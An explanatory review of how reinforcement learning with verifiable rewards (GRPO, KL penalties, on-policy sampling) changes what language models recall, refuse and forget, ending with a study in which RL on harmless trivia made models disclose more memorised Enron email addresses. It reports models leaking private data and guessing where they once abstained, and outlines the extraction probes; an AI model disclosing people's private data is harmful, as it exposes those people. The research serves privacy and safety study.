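# Side effects of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on what language models disclose, refuse and retain

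## What the training rewards and what it leaves unmeasured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result, code that must pass tests and short factual questions. The program scores each answer the model gives, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLVR is one of the main techniques behind models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

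The check usually covers only whether an answer is correct, but training can change other properties of the model as well. After RLVR a model may give out memorised facts that it seldom produced before, comply with harmful requests that it used to decline, guess where it used to admit ignorance, or lose knowledge and skills. Researchers have linked RL on factual questions to greater extraction of private data, but they have studied RL on mathematics mostly for its effects on refusal and forgetting. The link to private data may therefore not hold for training on mathematics alone.

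### From pretraining to RLVR

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of one open model family's development, including pretraining on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Most of a model's knowledge about the world comes from pretraining, along with any names, addresses and passages of books that the text contained.

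A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant, called an instruct model. In the basic method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. SFT maximises $\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid x^*, y^*_{<t})$, the summed log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer $y^*$, each given the prompt $x^*$ and the tokens before it. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.3 million such examples, some 90,000 of them about safety. It then underwent preference tuning, which trained it on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

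RLVR came last, as it usually does. The model has no reference answer to copy, so it writes its own answers, and the training acts on those. Researchers call training on-policy when the answers are fresh samples from the model being trained (a "policy" is a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs). In practice, RLVR is only roughly on-policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that developers tend to sample one large batch and make several updates from it, so the later updates use answers from a slightly outdated model.

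The checks are simple. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes matching an answer against a known one, running code, and testing for a constraint such as a required format. The constraint can be that the model must refuse, so the method can be used to reward refusal. But a developer has to choose to do this, since rewarding correct arithmetic does not also reward refusal.

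### One step of GRPO

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. That project scored answers with a learned reward model; in RLVR an automatic check takes its place. For each question GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them, and converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

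The group mean estimates how well the model currently does on this question. Earlier algorithms trained a second network to make that estimate. GRPO then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step, a mistake or a polite opening phrase.

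*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) found that RL on harmless facts raised extraction of memorised email addresses. Its scoring rule gives 1.0 to an answer that contains the correct string, 0.1 to any other non-empty answer, and 0 to an empty one. If the model answers a factual question eight times and gets it right once, the correct answer earns 1.0 and the other seven earn at most 0.1 each.

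- The mean is (1.0 + 7 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.2125.
- The standard deviation is √((0.7875² + 7 × 0.1125²) / 8) ≈ 0.2976.
- The correct answer's advantage is 0.7875 / 0.2976 ≈ 2.65.
- Each wrong answer's advantage is −0.1125 / 0.2976 ≈ −0.38.

So the one correct answer is reinforced seven times as strongly as each wrong answer is discouraged. Mroueh gives the general form. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for correct answers and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for the rest, and $p = 1/8$ yields the same two numbers. Giving wrong answers a reward of 0.1 instead of 0 changes nothing here, because the standardisation cancels the difference. The next time the model sees the question, it is somewhat more likely to give the correct answer, and the process repeats. For an idealised version of the algorithm, Mroueh proves that the success rate settles above that of the starting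 model, provided the starting model's rate was above zero.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0.1, every difference from the mean is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. It also learns nothing if all eight are right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. A correct answer that the model would give 5% of the time appears in about a third of groups of eight, and GRPO strongly reinforces it each time. GRPO is therefore well suited to making rare correct answers common, but much less suited to teaching facts the model has never seen, because it can't reinforce an answer the model never gives.

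The details of a scoring rule can matter too. If seven answers are wrong and the eighth is empty, the signs in the example flip, so the wrong answers each get +0.38 and the empty one gets −2.65. Under this rule a model learns to write something. A written "I don't know" scores 0.1, the same as a wrong guess, so a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and scores higher when it is right.

Recipes differ on whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that the division weights questions unequally by difficulty, and Ettinger and colleagues left it out. By Bay and Yearick's analysis, with right-or-wrong scoring, a question that the model gets right once in eight tries moves the weights 66% as strongly as one it gets right half the time if the recipe divides, and 44% as strongly if it does not. The choice probably affects how quickly training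 brings out facts that the model seldom produces, though this arithmetic alone cannot show by how much.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

The full GRPO objective adds two restraints to the advantages:

$$J(\theta)=\underset{q,\,i,\,t}{\mathrm{mean}}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

The mean runs first over the tokens $t$ of each answer, then over the answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$ to a question $q$, and last over the questions. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability of token $t$ under the current weights $\theta$ with its probability under the weights that produced the sample, and $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the clipped ratio, the nearest value to $\rho_{i,t}$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage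 favours. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, gives an example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, in which a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 from one batch, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. Clipping slows the rise of rare answers but doesn't prevent it, since 22 successive gains of 20% would take a token from 1% to over 50%. Clipping has no effect when a recipe makes a single update per batch, as *DeepSeekMath* did, because the ratio is still 1 when the update happens.

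The other restraint uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's on a given set of prompts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid q)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two models agree. If the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before RL, splits two answers 90 to 10 and the trained model splits them 50 to 50, it is about 0.51. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the training pays for such drift. (One line of research also uses this divergence to predict how much a model forgets.)

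Many recipes now set the KL weight $\beta$ to zero. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives 0.1 for the largest model of the previous Olmo generation. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped the term, which they call common practice, and reported no resulting instability. *DAPO* drops it on the ground that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because a second copy of the model did not fit into memory. However, in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term got worse over training when rewards were sparse, though those tests trained models from scratch and measured drift from the latest sampling model, not from a finished instruct model. Zhang and Mireshghallah also used a weight of zero, so nothing in their objective held the model near its starting behaviour.

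Even with a positive weight, the penalty can restrain drift less than it seems to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the model that made RLVR widely known, set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Because the reference kept changing, the penalty limited the speed of drift more than the total distance over the 10,400 steps.

### Training prompts and all other prompts

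Both the reward and the KL term are averages over the training questions. If those are all mathematics problems, the averages include no harmful requests or questions about private people. The reward can rise steadily whether behaviour on such prompts improves, worsens or stays the same, so the training curve doesn't show which has happened.

Yet every prompt runs through the same weights. If an update moves the weights by a small step of size $\eta$ in direction $g$, then the log-probability of some answer $y'$ to an unrelated prompt $x'$ changes by roughly

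$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\; g\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

The product on the right is positive when the weight changes that help on the training question also make $y'$ more likely, negative when they make it less likely, and rarely exactly zero. GRPO does not compute it for prompts outside the training set, so the only way to learn its sign and size is to test the model on those prompts before and after training.

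Developers have seen RL change behavior it did not target, for better and for worse. *DeepSeekMath* restricted RL to questions related to two English mathematics collections to see how it would affect performance elsewhere, and the score on CMATH, a Chinese test, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the precursor of DeepSeek-R1, was rewarded only for correct final answers and proper formatting. It became much better at mathematics, but it also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and open-domain questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance, and later added rewards for helpfulness and safety.

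Olmo 3 lists the sources of its roughly 105,000 RL prompts under mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no category for safety. The smaller reasoning model's safety score still rose over the RL stage, from 67.7 to 70.7. Its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 24.7 to 23.7, a drop that may be noise. Another language model graded the chat answers during training, so neither change can be attributed to the verifiable rewards alone.

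### Disclosure, retention and two kinds of refusal

Disclosure is the output of stored information, measured by how much a fixed set of prompts and samples extracts. Latent knowledge is information in a model's weights that ordinary questions don't bring out. Whether it counts as extractable depends on the prompts and the number of tries. Researchers often report recall@k, the share of targets that a model produces correctly in at least one of $k$ sampled answers. If a prompt brings out a fact in 1% of samples, ten samples have about a 10% chance of including it. If training raises the rate to 10% per sample, that chance rises to about 65%, a more than sixfold increase in disclosure even though the model has stored nothing new.

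A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model does not hold the information. Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that personally identifiable information (PII), such as a real person's email address, may be absent from ordinary outputs only because it is hard to elicit.

Retention means keeping the knowledge and skills the model had before the new training. A lower score is ambiguous here too, because a model that stops giving a correct answer may have lost the fact or may only have become less likely to produce it.

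"Refusal" covers two behaviours that need separate names. A safety refusal declines a request because fulfilling it would be harmful, as with instructions for a weapon. An abstention declines because the answer is unknown or the question has none. Papers that use one word for both can appear to contradict each other. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal rates often collapse after RLVR, while *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) concludes that RLVR maintains safety guardrails. The first finding concerns questions that models used to leave unanswered and now attempt, and the second concerns responses to harmful prompts, so the same model can get worse at abstaining while its safety refusals stay steady.

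Zhang and Mireshghallah counted a response to a request for private data as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm not able". This method does not distinguish a model that has learned to protect people's privacy from one that does not have the requested information, such as an address.

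## How reinforcement learning makes stored facts easier to reach

In pretraining, a language model learns to produce a fact when the surrounding words resemble those in which the fact first appeared. If a question uses different words or reverses the fact, the most probable answer can be wrong. For example, a model may correctly state where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet name the wrong band when asked who played their first gig at that club. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

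RLVR changes how probable each answer is, so it could in principle fix such failures without adding any facts to the model. Several experiments indicate that RL on factual questions does so. It is much less clear whether RL on mathematics does too.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, set out to separate the facts a model lacks from those it holds but cannot recall. They extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and generated ten questions about each. Two of the ten test whether the model has stored, or "encoded", the fact. For these the model sees the original passage, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. It then has to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. Four more questions ask for the fact without the passage, two in the original direction and two in reverse. (The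 last four are multiple-choice versions.) Each model answered every question eight times. If $g(q)$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$, the definitions are:

- A model has encoded a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for at least one of the two passage questions.
- A model knows a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for all four plain questions.

The encoding test always ran without thinking (the reasoning trace a model writes before its final answer). With thinking, a model might work out an answer it had never stored.

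By this measure, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26–34% when answering directly and 11–12% with thinking. Increasing model size improved storage more than recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not recallable grew to as much as 40% without thinking.

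Recall failed most often on obscure facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, however, reversed questions were no harder than the originals, so the models had stored the link in both directions.

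In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not give directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts rather than deducing or guessing them. It isn't proof, because deduction also draws on stored facts, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. The strict definition of knowing also makes the problem look somewhat larger than it is. A model that reliably answers three of the four plain questions counts as not knowing the fact, and thinking can then "recover" it by correcting only the fourth answer. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, and an email address that appeared on one obscure page may never have been in the weights.

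### What thinking contributes

Thinking can help language models answer even questions that have no steps to reason through, such as who was the tenth king of Nepal. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so they could compare the two modes without changing the weights. They used 1,000 questions from each of two factual tests and drew up to 100 answers per question. Thinking raised the chance that at least one answer was correct, however many they drew, and the advantage often grew with more samples. Multi-step questions did not benefit more than simple ones.

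One mechanism is that every extra token before the answer gives the model more computation, regardless of the token's content. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. To isolate its effect, they replaced the reasoning traces of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the original length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of hard factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain does not come just from running the model in thinking mode. Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a later comparison, so for a single answer the filler alone seems to supply most of the benefit. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, results got worse when the filler exceeded 2,048 tokens.

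The other mechanism, factual priming, depends on the content of the traces, which often listed related facts but seldom contained deductions. Gekhman and colleagues extracted those facts, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better than with meaningless text of the same length. In the Nepal example, the trace lists the kings in order. Without thinking, the model had failed to name the tenth king unaided, but it named him correctly when given the facts about the earlier kings.

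Since the model generates these facts itself, some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues had the same model check each one using web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct final answer, against 26.4% of those with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question, plotting the success rate with invented facts against the rate without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean no effect. This suggests a smaller effect than the raw percentages do, and part of it may be an artefact, since random error in the rate without invented facts flattens the line. Still, keeping only traces whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%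 on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

Thinking can lead a model to produce both real stored details and plausible inventions, so a model that gives more names or addresses when it thinks is not necessarily disclosing more real information.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Switching thinking on leaves the weights alone. To find out what RL does, researchers have to train a model on some facts and test it on others, so that it cannot have picked up the test answers during training. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, ran such an experiment, which is separate from Zhang and Mireshghallah's study of email addresses. They built it in four steps:

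1. They took 5,000 questions from PopQA and counted how often the subject and the answer of each question occur close together in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus.
2. Pairs that never occurred together became candidates for training, as facts the model had probably not seen. Pairs that occurred together more than 100 times became candidates for the test.
3. From both groups they kept only the questions that Qwen3-8B-Instruct answered wrongly in three separate runs. The model therefore starts at 0% on the test by construction.
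4. They made the two sets ask about different relations. The 731 training questions ask for directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors. Of the 208 test questions, 100 ask for composers and the rest for such things as parents, capitals and places of birth.

They then trained the model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it contained an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. The trained model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with only 0.96% after SFT on the same training questions with the reference answers as targets. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 7.05% after GRPO and 0.64% after SFT.

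The model could not have learned the test answers from the training questions, and the relations did not overlap. The most natural explanation is that RL made some stored facts easier to reach. The SFT result suggests that luck accounts for very little here, although a model retested on questions chosen because it failed them should get a few right by luck.

The experiment is small, however. The 10.1% is 21 of 208 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. Dolma is also a stand-in for Qwen3's training data, which is not public. Twenty-five of the test questions ask for a religion, sport, country or occupation, which a model could sometimes get right by guessing better, and the overall score does not separate better guessing from better recall.

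### Why fresh samples matter

To find out which part of RL produces the gain, Zhang and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct with each of six objectives, using the same data and settings. Three are versions of GRPO. Two use rejection sampling, which samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest as in SFT. The sixth is SFT.

| Objective | Training answers | New samples | Learns from wrong answers | Test questions correct |
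|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | None | No | 2 (0.96%) |
| Static rejection sampling | Model's own correct answers | Once, before training | No | 5 (2.40%) |
| Iterated rejection sampling | Model's own correct answers | Every batch | No | 20 (9.62%) |
| Offline GRPO | Model's own answers | Once, before training | Yes | 7 (3.37%) |
| Epoch-refresh GRPO | Model's own answers | Every pass through the data | Yes | 16 (7.69%) |
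| Online GRPO | Model's own answers | Before every update | Yes | 21 (10.1%) |

Drawing new samples during training made the largest difference. Iterated rejection sampling beat the static version by 7.2 points (confidence interval 3.4 to 11.5), and online GRPO beat offline GRPO by 6.7 points (2.9 to 11.1). With fresh samples, also learning from wrong answers made little difference, since online GRPO and iterated rejection sampling differed by a single question. The difference between refreshing samples every epoch and before every update was also too small to distinguish from chance.

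A plausible reason is that a static set contains only what the original model happened to get right. With repeated sampling, each round of training makes some rare answers more common, so they appear in the next round and training reinforces them again.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, agree about fresh samples but find that wrong answers matter too. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without reasoning text, and removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training set. Another language model judged the answers. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, GRPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo-2-7B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rejection sampling with repeated refreshes reached 36.7%, 25.3% and 27.0%, less than half of GRPO's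 gain in each case.

It is unclear why the two comparisons gave different results. Zhang and colleagues refreshed the samples every batch, which may have helped rejection sampling, and their model could reason before answering. Their test was also much smaller and contained only questions that the model had failed. But on-policy training did better than training on a fixed set of answers in both comparisons, so the evidence for that advantage is fairly strong.

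Yang and colleagues also measured how accessible each correct answer was before training by counting how often it appeared in 128 samples. Among the questions that the model initially got wrong, it answered about 84% correctly after RL when the correct answer had appeared in at least 65 samples, about 52% when it had appeared in 9 to 16, and 6–13% when it had never appeared.

The hardest questions, whose answers never appeared in the 128 samples, were also the most useful to train on. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. GRPO can only reinforce answers the model produces, but zero appearances in 128 samples are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.3%. Over many groups and several passes through the data, the model does produce some of these answers, and GRPO then reinforces them strongly.

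This explains how RL brings out particular answers in the training set, but not why it also makes facts outside the set easier to reach. Some more general change in how the model handles questions must be involved. The improvement carried over from one factual dataset to another, and it also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter model, whose score on Natural Questions rose from 34.6% to 49.6%. It did not extend to the SimpleQA test, where all three smaller models started at about 5% or less and stayed there. RL on facts seems to need a reasonable number of correct answers to reinforce.

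### Does RL teach models to search their knowledge?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the general change to better traversal, in which the model works through related knowledge step by step until it reaches the fact. Their evidence is mainly an observational comparison of eight pairs of released models, each with an instruct version and a reasoning version. On a multiple-choice test of what medical codes stand for, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% when asked directly, and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. When the prompt told the models to recall the hierarchy of codes first, V3 rose to 71.7% and the gap shrank from 24 points to 7.5, so V3 already had much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack. In a test on the hierarchy of patent codes, V3 recalled short paths better and R1 recalled long ones better, but the test had only 20 questions at each length.

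These pairs cannot isolate the effect of RL because, as Zhang and colleagues note, released models may have gone through several stages of training, any of which could explain a difference within a pair. The controlled experiment does isolate RL, but it measures only whether the model's answers are correct, not how the model reached them.

Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that traversal is not the full explanation, because their models improved without writing out any steps. Traversal may well help with medical codes, which have an explicit hierarchy, but RL can evidently improve recall of ordinary facts in some other way.

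### What this implies for training on mathematics

Most reasoning models learned to reason on mathematics and code. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether such models also reason well when recalling facts. They added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models, which should make no difference if the models already reason as well as they can by default.

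Factual recall improved slightly. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B rose from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 30.7% to 32.0% on Natural Questions. The average gain across models and tests was 0.8 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, three of the four models got slightly worse, while GPT-5.2 improved from 90.4% to 91.6%. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the models do not reason at their best by default when they recall facts.

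RL training made a much larger difference. After RL on TriviaQA, GPT-OSS-20B answered 70.0% of the test questions correctly, up from 60.1%. It also improved on questions from other sources, such as Natural Questions, where its accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. After SFT on correct reasoning traces written by the original model, accuracy on TriviaQA was only 63.8%, which fits the finding that a fixed set of samples is not enough.

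The reasoning traces grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and the trained model often just gave the right answer sooner. Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have* gives the example of a question about which writer's early work appeared in *Plain Tales from the Hills*. The original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore before answering "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model immediately answered Rudyard Kipling.

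This does not show that training on mathematics leaves recall unchanged. Ma and Hewitt did not compare models before and after such training, and developers seldom train a released model on mathematics alone. They found that RL on trivia could still improve GPT-OSS-20B by ten points after its earlier training.

Training on mathematics could also improve recall indirectly, by teaching a model to write long reasoning traces. Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 55.1% of the TriviaQA questions with reasoning and 41.4% when Ma and Hewitt forced it to skip the reasoning. If reasoning helps recall partly by adding computation, the habit of reasoning could help a model recall more facts, whichever subject it learned the habit from. But the smallest model they tested gained only about one point from reasoning, and forcing a model to skip reasoning that it always does may artificially lower its score. Olmo 3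 also got slightly worse on PopQA during its RL stage, which doesn't suggest a large improvement in recall, though that stage mixed mathematics with other tasks.

A direct test would train one instruct model on mathematics only and measure its recall of the same facts before and after, with thinking on and off. Neither Ma and Hewitt nor Zhang and colleagues ran this test. Ma and Hewitt did see transfer in the opposite direction, since GPT-OSS-20B also improved on MATH after training on trivia. Training on mathematics could therefore plausibly affect recall, but the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

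### Sharpening or new ability

Researchers also disagree about what RLVR does in general. On one view it sharpens the model, making answers that it could already produce more likely. On the other it also adds abilities that the model did not have. The usual way to test this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. (Recall@k is the same measure applied to facts.) If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, then

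$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@k for large $k$ measures how many it can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a model that solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time has an average pass@1 of 6%, but its average pass@256 is nearly 100% because it almost certainly solves both within 256 tries. If training raises the first rate to 90% and cuts the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% while average pass@256 falls to 50%.

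Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found this pattern in a range of models trained with RLVR. They sampled up to thousands of answers per question before and after training, and counted the questions that received at least one correct answer. One model of 1.5 billion parameters gained 48 questions, lost 175 and retained 2,388. All the other models also lost more than they gained, though the numbers were small for the larger ones. Luck can determine whether a model solves a question that it gets right only once in several thousand tries, but it should produce about as many gains as losses.

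Results on individual tasks show how much sharpening alone can achieve. On a hard graph-colouring task, another trained model solved 96% of the problems on the first try, against 12% for the original model. With 2,048 tries, both solved all of them. On a task about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% on the first try, against 4% for the original, but with 1,024 tries it solved 30%, against 40% for the original.

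Yang and colleagues found much the same pattern in the facts they studied. After RL, their models often did as well with one or two samples as they had with 16 or 32 before. With 256 samples each, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones, so Yang and colleagues describe the effect as unlocking knowledge rather than acquiring it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@k can hide new abilities. If RL slightly raises the success rate $p$ on a problem, pass@k rises by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. For $k = 256$, this factor is 256 when $p$ is zero, about 20 when $p$ is 1%, and practically zero when $p$ is 1/8. So once a model solves a problem in one of eight training samples, further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256. It can still concentrate probability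 on a few solutions, and other problems may then become harder to solve. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics for 20 passes through the data. On two difficult benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 tries, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

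A further experiment used only training problems for which all eight samples were wrong. Standard GRPO learns nothing from such a group, but this version gives wrong answers a fixed negative reward. This shifts probability away from the sampled mistakes and towards everything else, including correct solutions. Pass@256 then rose above that of the original model on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of the method matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested, but most of the gains were tiny. The largest, from 53.3% to 63.3%, was on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

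Even a rise in pass@k does not prove that RL gave a model new abilities. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 checkpoints of its RL training on school arithmetic. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still favour the view that RL sharpens existing abilities, because simple classifiers that detect arithmetic errors from the model's internal activations worked equally well at every checkpoint. They argue that the training changed the model's output but not how it represents mistakes internally. But a model could gain abilities without changing how it represents this one kind of error. The rise in pass@256 is also weak evidence of new abilities, since it amounts to about three of 128 problems. On a broader set of mathematics questions, Wu and colleagues found that the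 same model could solve 83 new questions after RL training but could no longer solve 104 others.

Most of the evidence is consistent with sharpening, in which reinforcement learning makes answers the model could already produce more likely. Training also adds some abilities, but the loss of others hides these gains. The dispute is partly about definitions. A language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, so "cannot solve" always means "did not solve in this many tries". Raising the success rate from one in a million to one in ten is strictly sharpening, but for anyone using the model it amounts to a new ability.

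Sharpening alone affects disclosure, because when a model gives a stored fact more often, a user is more likely to get it within a few tries. Someone prepared to ask thousands of times could often have obtained the fact from the original model, so this training mainly increases what a model discloses to people who make few attempts. The losses that Wu and colleagues counted suggest that it may also make some other stored facts harder to reach.

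## A test on memorised email addresses

An email address memorised in pretraining is a stored fact like any other, so RL on factual questions could make it easier to recall too. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested this by using RL to train three models on harmless trivia questions, and all three disclosed more real addresses afterwards. The largest model disclosed addresses for 74 out of 200 people, up from 31 before the training.

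Real recall is the most likely explanation for most of that increase. But Zhang and Mireshghallah did not compare RL on trivia with any other kind of training, so their result does not show whether RL is necessary or whether training on mathematics would have the same effect.

### How the experiment worked

The addresses come from the Enron corpus, more than 600,000 emails by employees of the energy company Enron. A US regulator made the emails public during its investigation of the company. Researchers have used the corpus for over twenty years, and at least one large public collection of training text, the Pile, includes it. The employees never agreed to the release, so Zhang and Mireshghallah published only totals and withheld the list of targets and the trained models.

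The experiment had five steps:

1. They extracted pairs of a name and a company address from the message headers. They discarded any address that one of six simple rules could build from the name, such as first name, dot, surname. From the remaining pairs they drew 200 people as targets.
2. They invented 100 more people as decoys and gave each a company address made of a few letters and a two-digit number. None of these addresses occurs in the corpus.
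3. They probed three instruct models for addresses: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters.
4. They trained each model with GRPO on 1,052 factual questions, none of which asked for an email address.
5. They repeated the probes every 15 training steps.

One probe is targeted and prompts the model for a named person's Enron address, using five phrasings and sampling ten answers to each. The score is recall@10, taken as the maximum over the phrasings, so each address seems to get up to 50 chances to appear. The other probe measures free recall by prompting the model, without any names, to list the Enron addresses it can. The score is the number of real addresses in the lists.

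The training questions come from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factual accuracy tests. Its developers collected questions that reflect what users want to know, favoured less popular topics, and required that Wikipedia support each answer. They kept only the questions that five open-weight models had all failed. GRPO needs some correct answers to reinforce, but Zhang and Mireshghallah sampled 16 answers per question and planned 15 passes through the set, which gave rare correct answers many chances to appear.

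They trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. All the training runs together took about 210 GPU-hours, which is small by the field's standards.

### What the models disclosed

For each model, Zhang and Mireshghallah compared the original with the checkpoint that scored highest on the targeted probe. The table converts their recall scores into numbers of people.

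| Model | Targeted recall | People out of 200 | Real addresses in free recall | Refusal rate on the targeted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 | 86.33% → 81.20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 | 12.88% → 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 | 8.78% → 8.78% |

These are net changes. If DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped giving some of the first 31 people's addresses, more than 43 people were newly exposed.

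As in the studies of factual recall, the original model might have produced many of the additional addresses given thousands of tries. The scores show that the addresses became easier to obtain within a few dozen tries.

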